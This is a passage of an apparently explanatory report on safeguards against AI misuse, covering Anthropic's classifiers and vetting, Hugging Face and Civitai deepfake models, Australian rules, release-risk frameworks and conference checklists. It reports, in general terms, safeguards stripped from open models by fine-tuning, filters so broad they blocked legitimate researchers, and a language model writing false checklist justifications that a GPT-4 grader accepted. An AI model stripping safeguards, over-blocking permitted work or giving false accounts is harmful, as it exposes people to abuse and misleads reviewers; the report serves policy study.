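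The bet is hard to judge from outside because Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacted to dangerous content but didn't report how often it failed to. Fallbacks could have fallen 85% because the classifier became more accurate or because it became more lenient, and telling which would require the number of dangerous requests it missed. Better accuracy is a plausible explanation, since the rewritten rules describe harmless uses in much more detail.

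The next version, Fable 5.1, somewhat eased the restrictions on security researchers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using it for programming could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the hacking filter per session, partly because the company now allowed the model to look for software flaws. That is much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Requests to write attack code or to test a network's defences by breaking in still went to a weaker model. Defenders need both, since an engineer may have to attack a system to prove that a flaw is real.

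The filters also measurably lower performance on ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of the gap may be chance, but Anthropic expects the filters' interventions to lower Fable's scores on such tests.

### Checking the person instead of the request

A vaccine researcher and an attacker may type the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. The developer can check who is asking. Anthropic offers people it has vetted a version of Fable called Mythos. Its Cyber Verification Program lets organisations that defend computer systems apply for models with looser hacking filters. Its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same with biology filters and leaves the other safeguards in place.

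Verification helps a large laboratory much more than a student, an independent researcher or someone who finds flaws in their spare time. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was still enrolling the first biologists in partnership with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had expanded both programmes by the launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It had first blocked most biology questions five months earlier.

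A vetted user can still misuse a model or have their password stolen by someone who will, so developers also monitor accounts. Monitoring can help them detect a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. A classifier checks one conversation at a time, but a search through a month of records may show that the same account made all the requests, or that thousands of new accounts are sending similar requests.

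Monitoring requires records, but many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none. With Fable 5, the company began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee read any of it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. Customers, including banks and hospitals, objected.

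Anthropic responded with a system in which the customer stores the records in its own cloud account and its staff carry out any human review, unless the customer arranges otherwise. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse. The system should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the customer also wants to stop that kind of misuse. It offers less protection if the customer itself is the attacker, so protection depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention, which left a gap in the monitoring that Anthropic had described in June as a defence against complex attacks.

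### When the filter decides the release

Anthropic now releases its strongest models only if their filters are good enough. In April 2026, it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a public release. In June, it accepted very broad filters in order to release Fable 5. In November, it decided its filters were not good enough for the next models.

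Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause would delay some model launches.

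Much of the press coverage merged the hold on releases with another decision in the same essay, to postpone the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. That delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The hold applies to models that may already be finished and has no fixed end date, lasting until the classifiers improve. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, including safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

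The hold gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to build better filters, since every week of delay costs it sales. It also pressures the company to decide that the filters are good enough. A developer can meet a standard for missed requests by blocking more, as Anthropic did with biology in June, so a useful standard would have to limit false positives too. For now, the company sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. In the essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits of all frontier developers.

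## Licences, access controls and hosting sites for downloadable models

Anthropic can delay a model until its filters improve, and can keep changing the filters after release, because users reach the model only through computers that Anthropic or a partner controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of this control. It cannot recall the release or make anyone run a filter that it ships separately. It also cannot see users' requests, so it cannot detect patterns of abuse or ban the people responsible.

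Each copy of a model includes the safeguards trained into its weights, but fine-tuning can remove most of them fairly cheaply. The remaining controls govern who may download a model, what terms they must accept, and which websites distribute it.

### Gated downloads

On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, a model's publisher decides whether people must apply to download it. By default, applicants share their username and email address with the publisher and get access at once. The publisher can instead approve each applicant by hand, and can ask further questions, for example about the applicant's employer or plans. Hugging Face leaves any checking of the answers to the publisher.

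When Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023, it limited access to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and company laboratories, and decided on applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta offered later versions to almost anyone who filled in a form and accepted the licence.

Requiring users to accept conditions before downloading a model probably deters some casual misusers and gives the publisher a list of addresses, but the effect depends on the publisher's motives. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026) describes a publisher that removed a model's safeguards and then required users to accept conditions before downloading it.

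### Licences that restrict use

Ordinary open-source licences let people use software for any purpose, whereas Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) prohibit specific uses. Stable Diffusion's original licence, a RAIL licence, prohibited using the model to exploit minors, harass people or spread falsehoods in order to harm someone. Anyone who passed on a modified version had to impose the same restrictions.

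Some licences also require a safeguard. In 2025, Black Forest Labs, the German developer of the Flux image generators, published a licence for a downloadable version. It requires users either to run a content filter or to review the model's output for unlawful material before sharing it. This is only a legal requirement, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without a filter.

No developer appears to have sued anyone for breaking a use restriction of this kind. A developer would have to learn what someone did on a private computer, identify them, and decide that the case was worth the cost. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and a licence has less force if it does not.

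The nearest thing to enforcement involved a company, Civitai, whose American site lets people share image generators and run them online. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI's acceptable use policy forbade sexually explicit output from its models. Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its online generator the day before to comply, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Stability AI knew who Civitai was and could see what it offered, and Civitai had a business to lose, none of which applies to someone running a downloaded copy at home.

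### Models made to depict real people

By the end of 2024, many image generators fine-tuned to depict a particular person were publicly available. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. Most were small add-on files that adjust a general image generator.

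Many of the people depicted were hardly celebrities. More than 1,000 of the models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one.

For the second count, Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads.

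| Variants | Hugging Face: examined | Depicting a real person | Civitai: examined | Depicting a real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Flux | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of the variants depicting a real person depicted a woman, and none of the descriptions that the researchers examined mentioned her consent.

The download figures do not show how many sexual images people made. A model downloaded once can produce thousands of pictures or none, and Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". The researchers suspect that uploaders disguised the models' purpose to stay within the rules, which seems likely given how many of the women were adult performers.

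Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, yet it hosted nearly 200 such variants. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but its rules did not clearly cover a model that could make them, as long as the people in the sample images on the model's page were clothed.

Civitai did much better where it enforced a clear prohibition. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no model designed to make them. The site reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing CSAM and was removing five to ten models a month. A hosting site therefore appears able to keep such specialised models off its pages if it enforces a ban, although general models can still produce this material.

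Civitai also let users pay others to make things for them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for depictions of real people, mostly famous women. Some were for explicit material, which Civitai's rules prohibited. The count is probably low because, for requests with explicit sample pictures, the researchers' software checked only the title and description and would have missed anyone identifiable only from the pictures.

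### Payment companies and Civitai

Payment processors changed Civitai's rules more than the licences had. In 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai stopped users from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost card payments from 23 May that year.

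The day before, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image based on a real person, however innocent. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), said the removal was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies and had to be finished that week. The site also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe.

The ban extended well beyond abusive models to include models of politicians for use in satire and models that people had made of their own faces. Payment companies have little reason to draw finer distinctions, because they bear the legal and reputational risk of wrongly allowing something and lose almost nothing by wrongly forbidding it. Users also have no public process for objecting to the companies' decisions.

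Uploaders kept access to their models for a short time before Civitai removed them, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found many of these models on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar service, which then "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure.

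Even so, 5,000 is about a seventh of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The two figures do not cover exactly the same things, and people may have shared other copies privately. But the ban probably made these models harder for a casual user to get.

Pressure from card companies also has a limit, because a site that no longer needs card payments has much less reason to follow their rules. In April 2026, Civitai moved its full catalogue and its mature content to a second site that accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's advertisement.

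### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is much larger than Civitai and hosts every kind of model. It had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when Nvidia, the chipmaker, agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). It also hosts Spaces, which are small applications that people build around a model. Anyone can use a Space in a web browser, without a powerful computer or technical skill.

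Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and any sexual content involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The site can remove content and suspend accounts.

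*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, tested how well this worked for image editing. In June 2026, its researchers used one plain request to ask nine top-ranked Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only about 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked the user's request or photograph.

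The researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but produced no images, to learn what people ask for. They received 1,081 submissions within a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (roughly 650 requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, almost always a woman. About 50 of the sexual requests concerned a minor.

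These percentages count submissions, not people. Because the Spaces never produced a picture, some users may have tried several times, which would inflate the share of whatever they requested. The result still shows that a Space with no sexual label attracts many sexual requests, so a publisher has good reason to expect them.

Hugging Face acknowledged a gap in safeguards among some developers but reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole site was technically impossible. This is fairly plausible, because each Space is a separate program written by a different person, so one filter would not fit them all. But Hugging Face could instead test popular image-editing Spaces before recommending them. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space will produce a non-consensual intimate image, and ran it on the site.

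Politicians responded quickly. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviewed Spaces, how many it had removed, and what had prevented it from filtering them. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content.

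Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but it can be hard to tell which models those are. In July 2026, it hosted more than 6,500 language models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In October, it took down one that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still on the site. A model that never refuses may be meant for legitimate work, since security engineers and novelists also run into refusals. If the site judges models only by their descriptions, however, an uploader can comply by rewriting the description.

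### Australia's standards

Australia has gone further than most countries by giving hosting sites their own legal duties. The *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, took effect on 22 December 2024. It covers child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and material showing extreme violence, crime or drug use, whether real or generated.

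The standard has separate categories for high-impact generative AI services, which people use to produce material, and model distribution platforms, which let people upload and share models. A distribution platform must set and enforce rules against misuse and respond to reports. Its terms must require whoever uploads a model to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk of people using it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone has used a model for this, it must take appropriate action.

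After consultation, the regulator dropped several other duties for these platforms, such as investing in new safety technology and assessing their own design. eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024) explains that companies had called some of the duties disproportionate and infeasible. A separate 2025 industry code on pornography and self-harm material also covers model distribution platforms.

The definition of a platform matters, as emails in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) show. In May 2025, eSafety told GitHub, the main site for sharing computer code, that it was a model distribution platform and probably not complying. It noted that copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been trained partly on CSAM, still seemed to be available there. GitHub replied that its file size limits made it unsuitable for distributing models, and that it could not detect misuse of models it did not run.

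eSafety answered that distributing models need only be one of a site's purposes, and that a site can allow something for which it is badly suited. It also counted code that helps people use models hosted elsewhere. That is a broad reading, and it could cover almost any site for sharing code. GitHub's point about detection is correct, but it applies to every site that offers downloads. The standard mostly avoids the problem by asking platforms to set rules and act on what they learn, which does not require watching people use the models.

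eSafety held off most enforcement for the first six months. In September 2025, it formally warned a British company that ran three of the world's most used nudification services, with about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company had no safeguards against making child sexual exploitation material and had advertised an option for schoolgirl images. By November, it had withdrawn the services from Australia. The regulator expected fewer schoolchildren to become victims, which is reasonable, though it published no measurements, and people elsewhere could still use the services.

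Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety, the Australian regulator, warned it that Australians were misusing models from the site. The new terms impose on uploaders the duty that the standard requires, and they apply to all account holders, not only Australians. According to eSafety, Hugging Face must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and companies that fail to comply face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

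The nudification company therefore changed what Australians could do, whereas Hugging Face mainly revised its requirements for uploaders. Eight months later, AI Forensics found almost no moderation in image-editing Spaces. The Australian terms concern children and terrorism and do not directly cover intimate images of adults, but a Space that undresses anyone in a photograph can also be used on photographs of children.

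### The case for open weights

Stricter controls on hosting sites would also affect much legitimate work. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open weights can support innovation, competition and transparency, and can spread decisions about AI among more people. A small company can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one, and a hospital can run a model without sending patients' records elsewhere.

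Safety research depends on open weights too. Kim and colleagues needed Stable Diffusion's weights to develop a better way of removing the model's ability to generate nudity. Outsiders also cannot measure how well a safeguard survives fine-tuning unless they can fine-tune the model. EU law recognises some of these benefits by exempting certain open-source models from part of its documentation duties.

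Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a similar case, adding that open weights help distribute leadership in AI among companies, institutions and communities. Nvidia profits from the spread of these models because it sells the chips that run them. This interest does not make the argument wrong, and companies that sell access to closed models have an equally obvious interest in arguing the opposite.

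### Judging a release by the harm it adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches or older tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

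1. Specify the threat: who would do what, and to whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of Bengio and colleagues' review, described broad agreement by January 2025 that this was the right way to assess openness. There is less agreement about the results. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

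Whether a release appears to add risk can also depend on what the model is compared with. A closed model is not really an alternative if its filters block the capability in question. Wallace and colleagues warned that comparing each model only with its latest rivals lets small risks add up. If ten releases in a row each raise expected harm by 5%, together they raise it by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with those available at a fixed earlier date.

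The comparison can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that downstream fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections after release, and recommends explicit triggers for measuring the difference. Repeating the comparison helps developers decide about the next model, but they cannot recall one they have already released.

#### Nudification

Photo-editing software could already turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, but a pupil with no technical skill would have needed time and practice to make a convincing one. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Open-weight image generators as a group therefore added a great deal of risk, even though closed models of similar or better quality existed.

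A new open generator may increase harm even when an older one is already available, though the size of the increase is harder to estimate. Stable Diffusion had been public for two years when Flux came out in August 2024, yet uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped that month, and by December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons there depicted real people. Some of their creators would otherwise have made Stable Diffusion versions, and the total was already rising, but Flux's better pictures and easier customisation probably did increase the harm.

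Convenience matters at least as much as quality. A set of weights on Hugging Face may be useless to the pupil, while a Space (an app hosted on the site) built on the same weights does the whole job in a browser. The Space therefore carries a much higher marginal risk than the files, and the hosting site can remove it without taking the weights away from researchers. This is the strongest reason to moderate hosted tools more strictly than downloads.

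#### Dangerous knowledge

For biology, the argument has more often favoured release. OpenAI, for instance, published gpt-oss partly because comparable open-weight models already existed. But this reasoning makes it much easier to justify releasing a second model of a given ability than the first, so a lot depends on how carefully the first developer tested its model.

Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model in September 2026 and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. A ready-made unrestricted version adds little for skilled criminals, who could remove the restrictions themselves, but it adds more for the much larger number of people who could not. Defenders also gain from a capable model that they can run privately,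 and nobody has measured whether this benefit is larger than the harm.

Errors are also easier to detect with nudification than with biological weapons. Researchers can count models, downloads and requests, and a hosting site can respond when the numbers rise. Biological attacks would be extremely rare, so years without one would be weak evidence that a release had been safe, and a single attack might kill many people. Nearly all the useful evidence about that kind of risk therefore has to come before the weights are public.

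## Safeguards that researchers declare in their papers

Many open models and datasets are released with an academic paper, and the first outside check on their safeguards is often a form. This section draws most on the checklist from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, which review whole papers as journals do in other fields, so a conference can set conditions on how they report their work. NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that omits the checklist.

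### Item 11

The current checklist has 16 questions, on subjects such as error bars, licences and the treatment of human participants. Item 11 covers whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a short justification.

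The guidance under the question suggests that developers make users accept guidelines or restrictions before getting access to a model, or that they add safety filters. Authors who scraped a dataset from the web should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. The guidance says that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers don't need any, but it encourages authors to "make a best faith effort".

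These are only examples, but neither does much to protect open weights. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, but the guidance does not mention it. For scraped data, it mentions only images, although text can expose people too.

The meaning of "N/A" is also unclear. Under item 11, it means that the paper poses no such risks, but NeurIPS's general guide to the checklist, as of April 2026, also lets authors use it when information is "Not Available". An author who had put no safeguards on a risky model could therefore answer "N/A", and readers would think the model was harmless.

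### What reviewers do with the answer

Reviewers, the area chairs who supervise them and the ethics reviewers can see the answers. The guide asks reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but adds that "No" or "N/A" is generally not a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) only tells reviewers to "feel free to use" the checklist as a tool. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, which explain how to judge a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, mention neither the checklist nor safeguards.

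Ethics review has more force. A reviewer can flag a paper for a major concern, such as safety and security or data privacy. Ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors can respond. The ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the conference's program chairs can, regardless of its scientific quality. The handbook's examples of a clear ethics concern include a paper that fails to discuss how others could misuse its method, though even a clear concern may be resolved by revising the paper.

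Under NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics*, researchers should release high-risk models with the necessary safeguards, whereas in item 11 of the checklist they only state whether the paper describes any. NeurIPS can investigate breaches after publication and revoke a paper's published status. An author who gives a false "Yes" therefore runs some risk, but only if somebody compares the paper with the release. Reviewers may be unable to do this, because the model may not be public until after they have finished.

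### From impact statements to a checklist

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. In 2020, it began requiring a broader impact statement in each paper and set up ethics review. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The new checklist covered reproducibility and social harm. Authors no longer had to write a separate impact section, but any discussion of impact now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

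The early checklists had no question about safeguards. NeurIPS's *2022 Paper Checklist Guidelines* mention gated release only as an example of how authors might reduce a harm they had identified. By 2024, NeurIPS had added a question about safeguards as item 11, in almost its present wording.

The current form also lacks a useful question from the 2022 version, which asked researchers whether they had discussed personal information or offensive content in their data and told them to explain how they had checked. Researchers should still minimise the exposure of personal data under the code of ethics. But the old question would have prompted the makers of datasets like CommonPool to explain how they had looked for documents such as résumés and passports, while the guidance for item 11 would have prompted them only about unsafe images.

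LAION-5B shows how little reviewers could have caught with either version of the checklist item. Schuhmann and colleagues published the dataset in NeurIPS's datasets track in 2022, and their paper openly described its filters and their limits. They could honestly have answered "Yes" to item 11 of today's NeurIPS checklist and given more detail than it requires. Nobody could have discovered the dataset's links to child sexual abuse material by reading the paper.

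### The ACL checklist

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, has its own checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to those conferences, based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

The ACL checklist has no separate question about safeguards. One question asks whether authors discussed potential risks, and the guidance suggests explaining how to protect their system against misuse. Another asks whether they specified the intended use of anything they created. ACL also kept a question that NeurIPS dropped, about personal information and offensive content in the data, and extended it to ask what authors did to protect or anonymise people.

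ACL is stricter than NeurIPS about incomplete answers. Authors must name the section where the information appears if they answer "Yes" and explain why if they answer "No". ACL Rolling Review rejects without review any submission that systematically fails to do this. It can also reject a submission without review if the form is filled in misleadingly, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). NeurIPS also asks for section references, but its stated penalty is for leaving out the whole checklist.

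For a high-risk model, combining the NeurIPS and ACL checklists would be better than using either alone. NeurIPS asks more directly about release, while ACL has better questions about data and a clearer penalty for vague answers.

### What authors write

Five papers from 2026 illustrate the range of answers to item 11, but they don't show how common each kind of answer is. Authors fill in the form before they submit, so a completed form doesn't mean that NeurIPS accepted the paper.

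The shortest "Yes" answers only refer readers to another part of the paper. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), for example, refers them to an appendix for safeguards on the "responsible release of data". NeurIPS asks for this kind of answer, though it looks evasive. The drawback is that readers can't tell from the answer what the risk was or what the researchers did about it.

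*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) also answers "Yes", but names no section. Its justification refers to safeguards for the use of "the findings and questionnaires". Questionnaires may deserve some care, but they are very different from the image generators and scraped datasets that item 11 gives as examples. Because a paper with little to safeguard can answer "Yes", counting those answers would be a poor way to measure how many risky releases have protection.

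Two papers answer "N/A". *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) gives the justification that "none of that applies to our paper". *ARA* (2026) does include a dataset, along with a method for assessing whether research can be reproduced, but states that neither has "a risk of misuse". That may well be right, but the form has no question about the reasoning behind this conclusion, and a developer who had overlooked a risk would give the same answer.

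*FlashControl* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest "Yes" to item 11. It describes an image generator that follows a guide such as an outline or a pose and takes about 0.04 seconds per picture, compared with 2.2 seconds for ControlNet, an established method. The researchers acknowledge that this makes misleading pictures easier to produce. They list "usage restrictions, provenance or watermarking tools when possible", and content filters "inherited from the underlying pretrained generators".

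Their other answers show that these safeguards have not yet protected a release. Asked about open code, they say they have not provided the code or the trained models and plan to do so on publication, subject to company policy. Item 11 asks about safeguards already in place, but their "Yes" describes a plan. The words "when possible" also leave the researchers free to drop the watermark.

The inherited filters may also be missing or weakened in the new model. Nguyen and colleagues built versions of their generator on three existing models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1. If a model's filter is a separate program, like the one that came with the first Stable Diffusion, it does not carry over unless the researchers package it with their model. If the safeguard is in the weights, the researchers' fine-tuning may have weakened it. The paper's benchmarks measure picture quality, speed and faithfulness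 to the guide, but not whether a safeguard still works. A developer who relies on an inherited filter needs to retest it in the new model.

### The checklist assistant

In 2024, NeurIPS let authors try a tool that checked their answers to its paper checklist before they submitted. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe the tool in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, it gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the paper, the author's answer and justification, and the official guidance. GPT-4 looked for discrepancies, suggested improvements and gave a score. Authors took part voluntarily, and reviewers never saw the results.

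The tool received 234 submissions, covering 184 papers. Authors answered "Yes" to most questions, but many chose "N/A" for safeguards. The tool accepted many of the "N/A" answers about theory and human participants. Goldberg and colleagues do not report that it did so for safeguards, which could mean that authors dismissed the question too easily or that GPT-4 applied too strict a standard.

There is good reason to suspect the second. Every submission got a "needs improvement" mark on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got one on 12 or more, so getting such a mark did not set careless submissions apart from the rest. In the survey afterwards, 52 responses described problems with the tool, including 20 that called it inaccurate and 14 that called it too strict.

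The advice on safeguards was also rather general. Goldberg and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the tool's comments into themes. The most common theme for this question was responsible research, ethics and privacy, which appeared 199 times across the 234 submissions. A theme covering technical safeguards, future research and long-term support appeared only 38 times.

Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the tool, about 70% found it useful and about 70% planned to change something. Most of the changes they described were modest. Fourteen planned to improve their justifications on the form, six to add details about experiments, data or computing, and two to correct a wrong answer.

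In 40 cases, an author submitted the same paper twice. Authors changed at least one answer in 22 of these and at least one justification in 39. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Longer justifications may help readers find information, but they are not evidence that anyone added a filter or restricted a download.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could raise their scores without improving their papers. They had another language model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper, and the tool accepted them.

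Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so a new assistant would probably make fewer mistakes and notice more false statements. But the 2024 tool read only the text of the paper and ignored external links, so it could not have checked whether a download page was gated or a filter came with the code. A better model alone would not remove that limit. Where a release exists, an assistant that could inspect it would be much more useful for item 11.

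### The case for an unenforced form

A form can change what researchers do even if nobody checks the answers. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the checklist in the paper template so that researchers would notice it while they could still act on it. Someone who reads item 11 a month before releasing a model has time to add an access form or look for unsafe images. The checklist adds little work, since researchers writing a theory paper can answer "N/A".

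Publishing checklists puts some pressure on the researchers who fill them in. NeurIPS now requires accepted papers to include the checklist, which it only encouraged in 2021. ACL has published its checklists since EMNLP 2025, partly in the hope that researchers will think more carefully if everyone can see their answers. This is plausible, because researchers care about their reputations and critics can quote public answers.

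The checklist-assistant experiment offers a little support. Three of the authors who submitted twice changed their answer on social impact from "N/A" to "Yes". But they were volunteers responding to detailed feedback, and Goldberg and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the changes to the tool. A form without feedback would probably have less effect. Measuring the question's effect on safeguards would require comparing similar releases by authors who were and were not asked it.

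*FlashControl* includes a user study with 279 people. Its researchers answered "No" to the form's questions about participants' instructions and ethics approval. They admitted that the paper did not state whether an ethics board had approved the study, and wrote that they should clarify this. Readers might otherwise have missed the omission. The form seems to work best on questions like these, whose answers are plain facts about the paper.

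Authors can already revise their NeurIPS checklist before the final version of a paper appears, and by then many will have a model or dataset ready to publish. Under item 11, which covers safeguards, NeurIPS could ask them at that point to link to the access page or filter and report how they tested it. Answering would take a few minutes and give readers a claim they could check.

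## Government review before a model is released

Governments can keep a model off the market, which a conference cannot do by rejecting a paper. China, the EU and the United States now each review some models around the time of release. Their reviews differ in what a company has to hand over, who examines it, and whether anyone has defined what counts as passing.

| | China | EU | United States |
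|---|---|---|---|
| What the company submits | A safety assessment of each new public service | A public summary of training data, and technical documents on request; for the most capable models, risk assessments too | Early access to the model, under a framework the government calls voluntary |
| Who checks | The company or an assessor it hires, then the internet regulator | The company, then the European Commission | The federal government |
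| What counts as passing | Fixed scores on tests of data and answers | No score; the company has to fulfil its duties | Unpublished |
| What escapes | Anything not offered to the public in mainland China | Small models, most fine-tuned versions and, for some duties, open-source models | Less capable models, and foreign models that people download |

### China's register

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that use a model only internally or laboratories that never open their models to the public.

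Review is compulsory for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. This almost certainly includes open-ended chatbots. The company applies through its local cyberspace office, and a service with its own model must also file with the national regulator. An app that only calls a model already on file needs just a local registration.

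By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 services and 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Apps must display the name and number of the registered model they use.

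These totals don't show how strict the review is, because they leave out companies that failed or gave up. Review is fairly quick in Beijing, which has the most filed models of any Chinese city. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that filing there takes two months on average.

Many products also break the rules after launch or never register. The Chinese law firm Merits & Tree noted in its monthly AI bulletin in July 2026 that a CAC campaign had acted against more than 14,000 AI products. That is over six times the number on the register, although some may have broken rules unrelated to registration.

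### What the Chinese standard tests

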